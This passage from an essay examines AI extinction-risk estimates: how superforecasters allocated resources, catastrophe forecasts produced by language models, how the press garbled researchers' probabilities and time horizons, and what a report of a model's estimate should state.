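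The XPT's organisers asked participants how they would divide three resources among the risks: an extra $10,000, 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on such risks. Hadshar reports that both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share on all three questions, except that in the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and put AI second.

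Hadshar suggests that the participants saw AI risk as underfunded at the margin. Someone can consistently think that preventing nuclear war deserves more money in total, but that the next $10,000 should go to AI risk because much less has been spent on it. Superforecasters and experts disagreed widely about the probability of extinction by AI, yet both groups gave AI risk the largest share of the extra money, which suggests that their disagreement mattered little to how they allocated it.

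### When a language model supplies the number

Kauk's survey cost about a cent per answer, so anyone can now get extinction estimates repeatedly and publish whichever one suits them. The low cost also makes regular measurement possible. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a public dashboard of catastrophe forecasts that four leading models update every week. Each model does its own web research and gives reasons and sources for its forecasts, which is closer to the explanation Narayanan and Kapoor want than a number alone.

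The institute's launch announcement, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), compares the models' median estimates with those of its expert panel on similar questions. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's people.

| Outcome | Four models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
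| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models' probabilities were two to three times the experts', and they also varied from model to model. For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, the estimates ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), a fivefold difference that isn't visible in the headline figure of 6%. The four models' estimates show little of the apparent consensus that Kauk warned about.

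A model may also not be neutral, even though it has no career or political party. All four of AIRO's launch models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the technology in question and decide how to train the models. It isn't obvious which answer would suit these companies, because a low estimate reassures customers and regulators, while a high one suggests a very powerful product.

Nobody is accountable for a model's forecast as a human forecaster is for their own. Hickman argues for stating probabilities partly because people who do so stake their reputations, so others can stop listening to those who are repeatedly wrong. A parliamentary committee can also call an expert back to explain an old estimate, whereas a developer may have withdrawn a model before anyone thinks to question its estimate. An official who relies on a model's number therefore has to defend it personally, and "the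 model gave 10%" is an even weaker reason to offer the public than "the experts gave 3%".

### Ten percent by when?

In September 2026 extinction odds became front-page news, and news reports soon left out the details. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned in a post that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that the post got over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed publicly and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

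"Within the next decade" means by 2036, but many readers took it to mean by 2030. The Irish Times used the earlier date in its headline, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). In *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, Chen (2026) attached Hubinger's probability to Coxon's deadline. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, an article warning readers about the number, Shendruk (2026) quoted Hubinger correctly but then restated the claim as a chance of more than 10% by 2030. In *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Brown (2026) wrote "within the decade", which could mean either date. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), gave no date.

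A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years comes to only about 4.4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger's own figure for 2030 may well be even lower, because Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considers current risks low and was worried about a future without proper safeguards.

Other researchers added estimates that looked comparable but weren't. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two of them. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Readers who see 10%, 50% and 70% side by side will probably take them as answers to the same question.

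The outcome an estimate refers to can also change when people repeat it. According to Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in precise questions, cites this in its announcement of AIRO as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

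Several critics, including Wright (2026) in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, concluded that people should stop giving such numbers. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that the public takes a percentage from the head of an alignment team as an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event. But warnings without numbers can be ambiguous. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One reader may take "meaningful" to mean 1% and another 30%.

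People can just as easily repeat a model's estimate without its definition. Kauk's 10% and Hubinger's 10% are estimates of different events. Hubinger's is for extinction within ten years, while Kauk's, which comes from models, also covers permanent disempowerment and has no deadline. Someone who accepted Hubinger's estimate should give a higher answer to Kauk's question, so the matching figures don't confirm each other.

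### What official risk registers leave out

Governments already rank dangers, usually by methods that exclude extinction. For the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each hazard, the worst plausible version after they discard highly unlikely variations. They then place the scenario in one of five impact bands and one of five likelihood bands, usually for the next five years. The lowest likelihood band covers everything below 0.2%, and the highest impact band begins at about 1,000 deaths.

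Officials discard the unlikely variations of each risk, which mostly removes extinction. If they kept it, the bands would be too coarse to be useful. The superforecasters' 0.38% probability of extinction from AI by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about 0.02% in any five years. That would fall in the lowest likelihood band, along with extinction from engineered pathogens, which they considered 38 times less likely. Extinction would also fall in the same impact band, the highest, as an accident that kills 2,000 people. The 2023 edition treated AI mainly as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge without a likelihood score of its own.

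This design is sensible for a document that helps hospitals and local councils prepare for emergencies, because no council can prepare for extinction. But a risk can be missing from the register without anyone having judged that it deserves no money. In the United States, a 2022 law requires a separate assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years, with expert estimates of their likelihood and consequences.

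A model's estimate of 10% has no deadline, so it couldn't go into a five-year band or a 30-year assessment without more work.

### Possible uses of a model's estimate

The least justified use of these numbers is as independent evidence about the level of risk, because the models' answers probably repeat published opinion. Until there is evidence that the models add information, their estimates should have little or no weight in judging how large a risk is.

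The surveys summarise published opinion better than a language model's estimate does, because they specify whose opinion they report and show how much people disagree. Specifying the group matters because almost the same question produced very different medians among AI researchers and the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

Models are more useful for a first look at a long list of hazards that nobody has studied. At Kauk's prices, asking one model about 1,000 hazards five times each would cost around $50. Models also seem better at ranking ordinary risks than at estimating their probabilities. The main danger is that a model will miss a hazard people rarely write about, so a low score shouldn't permanently remove anything from the list. People could study the 50 hazards with the highest scores and a random 50 of the other 950. If two of the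 random 50 were serious, the model would probably have missed about 38 of the 950, and nobody should rely on its ranking.

People can also use a model to look for flaws in a human estimate, such as a contradiction among Hickman's three figures or an obvious route missing from a chain of events. They can check whether the flaw exists without trusting the model's own forecast, and a bad suggestion wastes only a few minutes.

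The same is true of scenarios and of cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people to develop 75 such questions about AI. A model could draft hundreds for people to sort through, although tests on ordinary forecasts suggest that models are poor at predicting which questions matter.

Scenarios can be more useful than an accurate number. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells the story of strategic planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but they had not seriously considered that the computing might happen on laptops and game consoles. A government with a correct figure for AI risk would be in a similar position if it did not know what form the danger would take.

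The remaining use is to record how estimates change. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger compares this to the surveys of professional forecasters that have tracked expected inflation and growth since the 1960s. Those forecasts can be checked against the economy, whereas a record of extinction estimates shows only how opinion changes. It could still be useful, for instance for seeing whether models' estimates rise as the models become more capable.

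Such a record can mislead when the models change. AIRO uses the most capable model from each of four families, so it replaces models as better ones appear. If a new model with an estimate of 7.5% replaced Claude Opus 5, with its estimate of 1.5%, the median for 2050 would rise from 6% to somewhere between 6.75% and 7.5%, even if no model's estimate had changed. Running the old and new models side by side for a few months would separate the effect of replacing models from changes in their estimates. The dashboard's figures also change for reasons that are hard to identify. The announcement gave 6% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, while Harford's column, published the following month, gave less than 5%.

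### What to report with the number

Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind a forecast. For a language model's estimate, a responsible report should state at least:

- **Wording:** the exact question and answer format, including any examples or background text in the prompt.
- **Horizon:** the date by which the event must happen, or the fact that there is none.
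- **Definition:** what counts as the outcome, and whether it includes disempowerment or disasters with survivors.
- **Model:** its name and version, the date, the reasoning setting, and whether it could search the web.
- **Runs:** how many times each model answered the question.
- **Spread:** how much the answers varied between runs and between models.
- **Human comparison:** what people answered to the same question, and which people they were.

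This takes more space than "AI puts the risk at 10%", but it still fits in a paragraph. For Kauk's study it could read:

On 6 November 2026, 241 language models estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline. The prompt also described four possible causes. The models had no web access and answered five times at each reasoning setting. At default settings, the median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.
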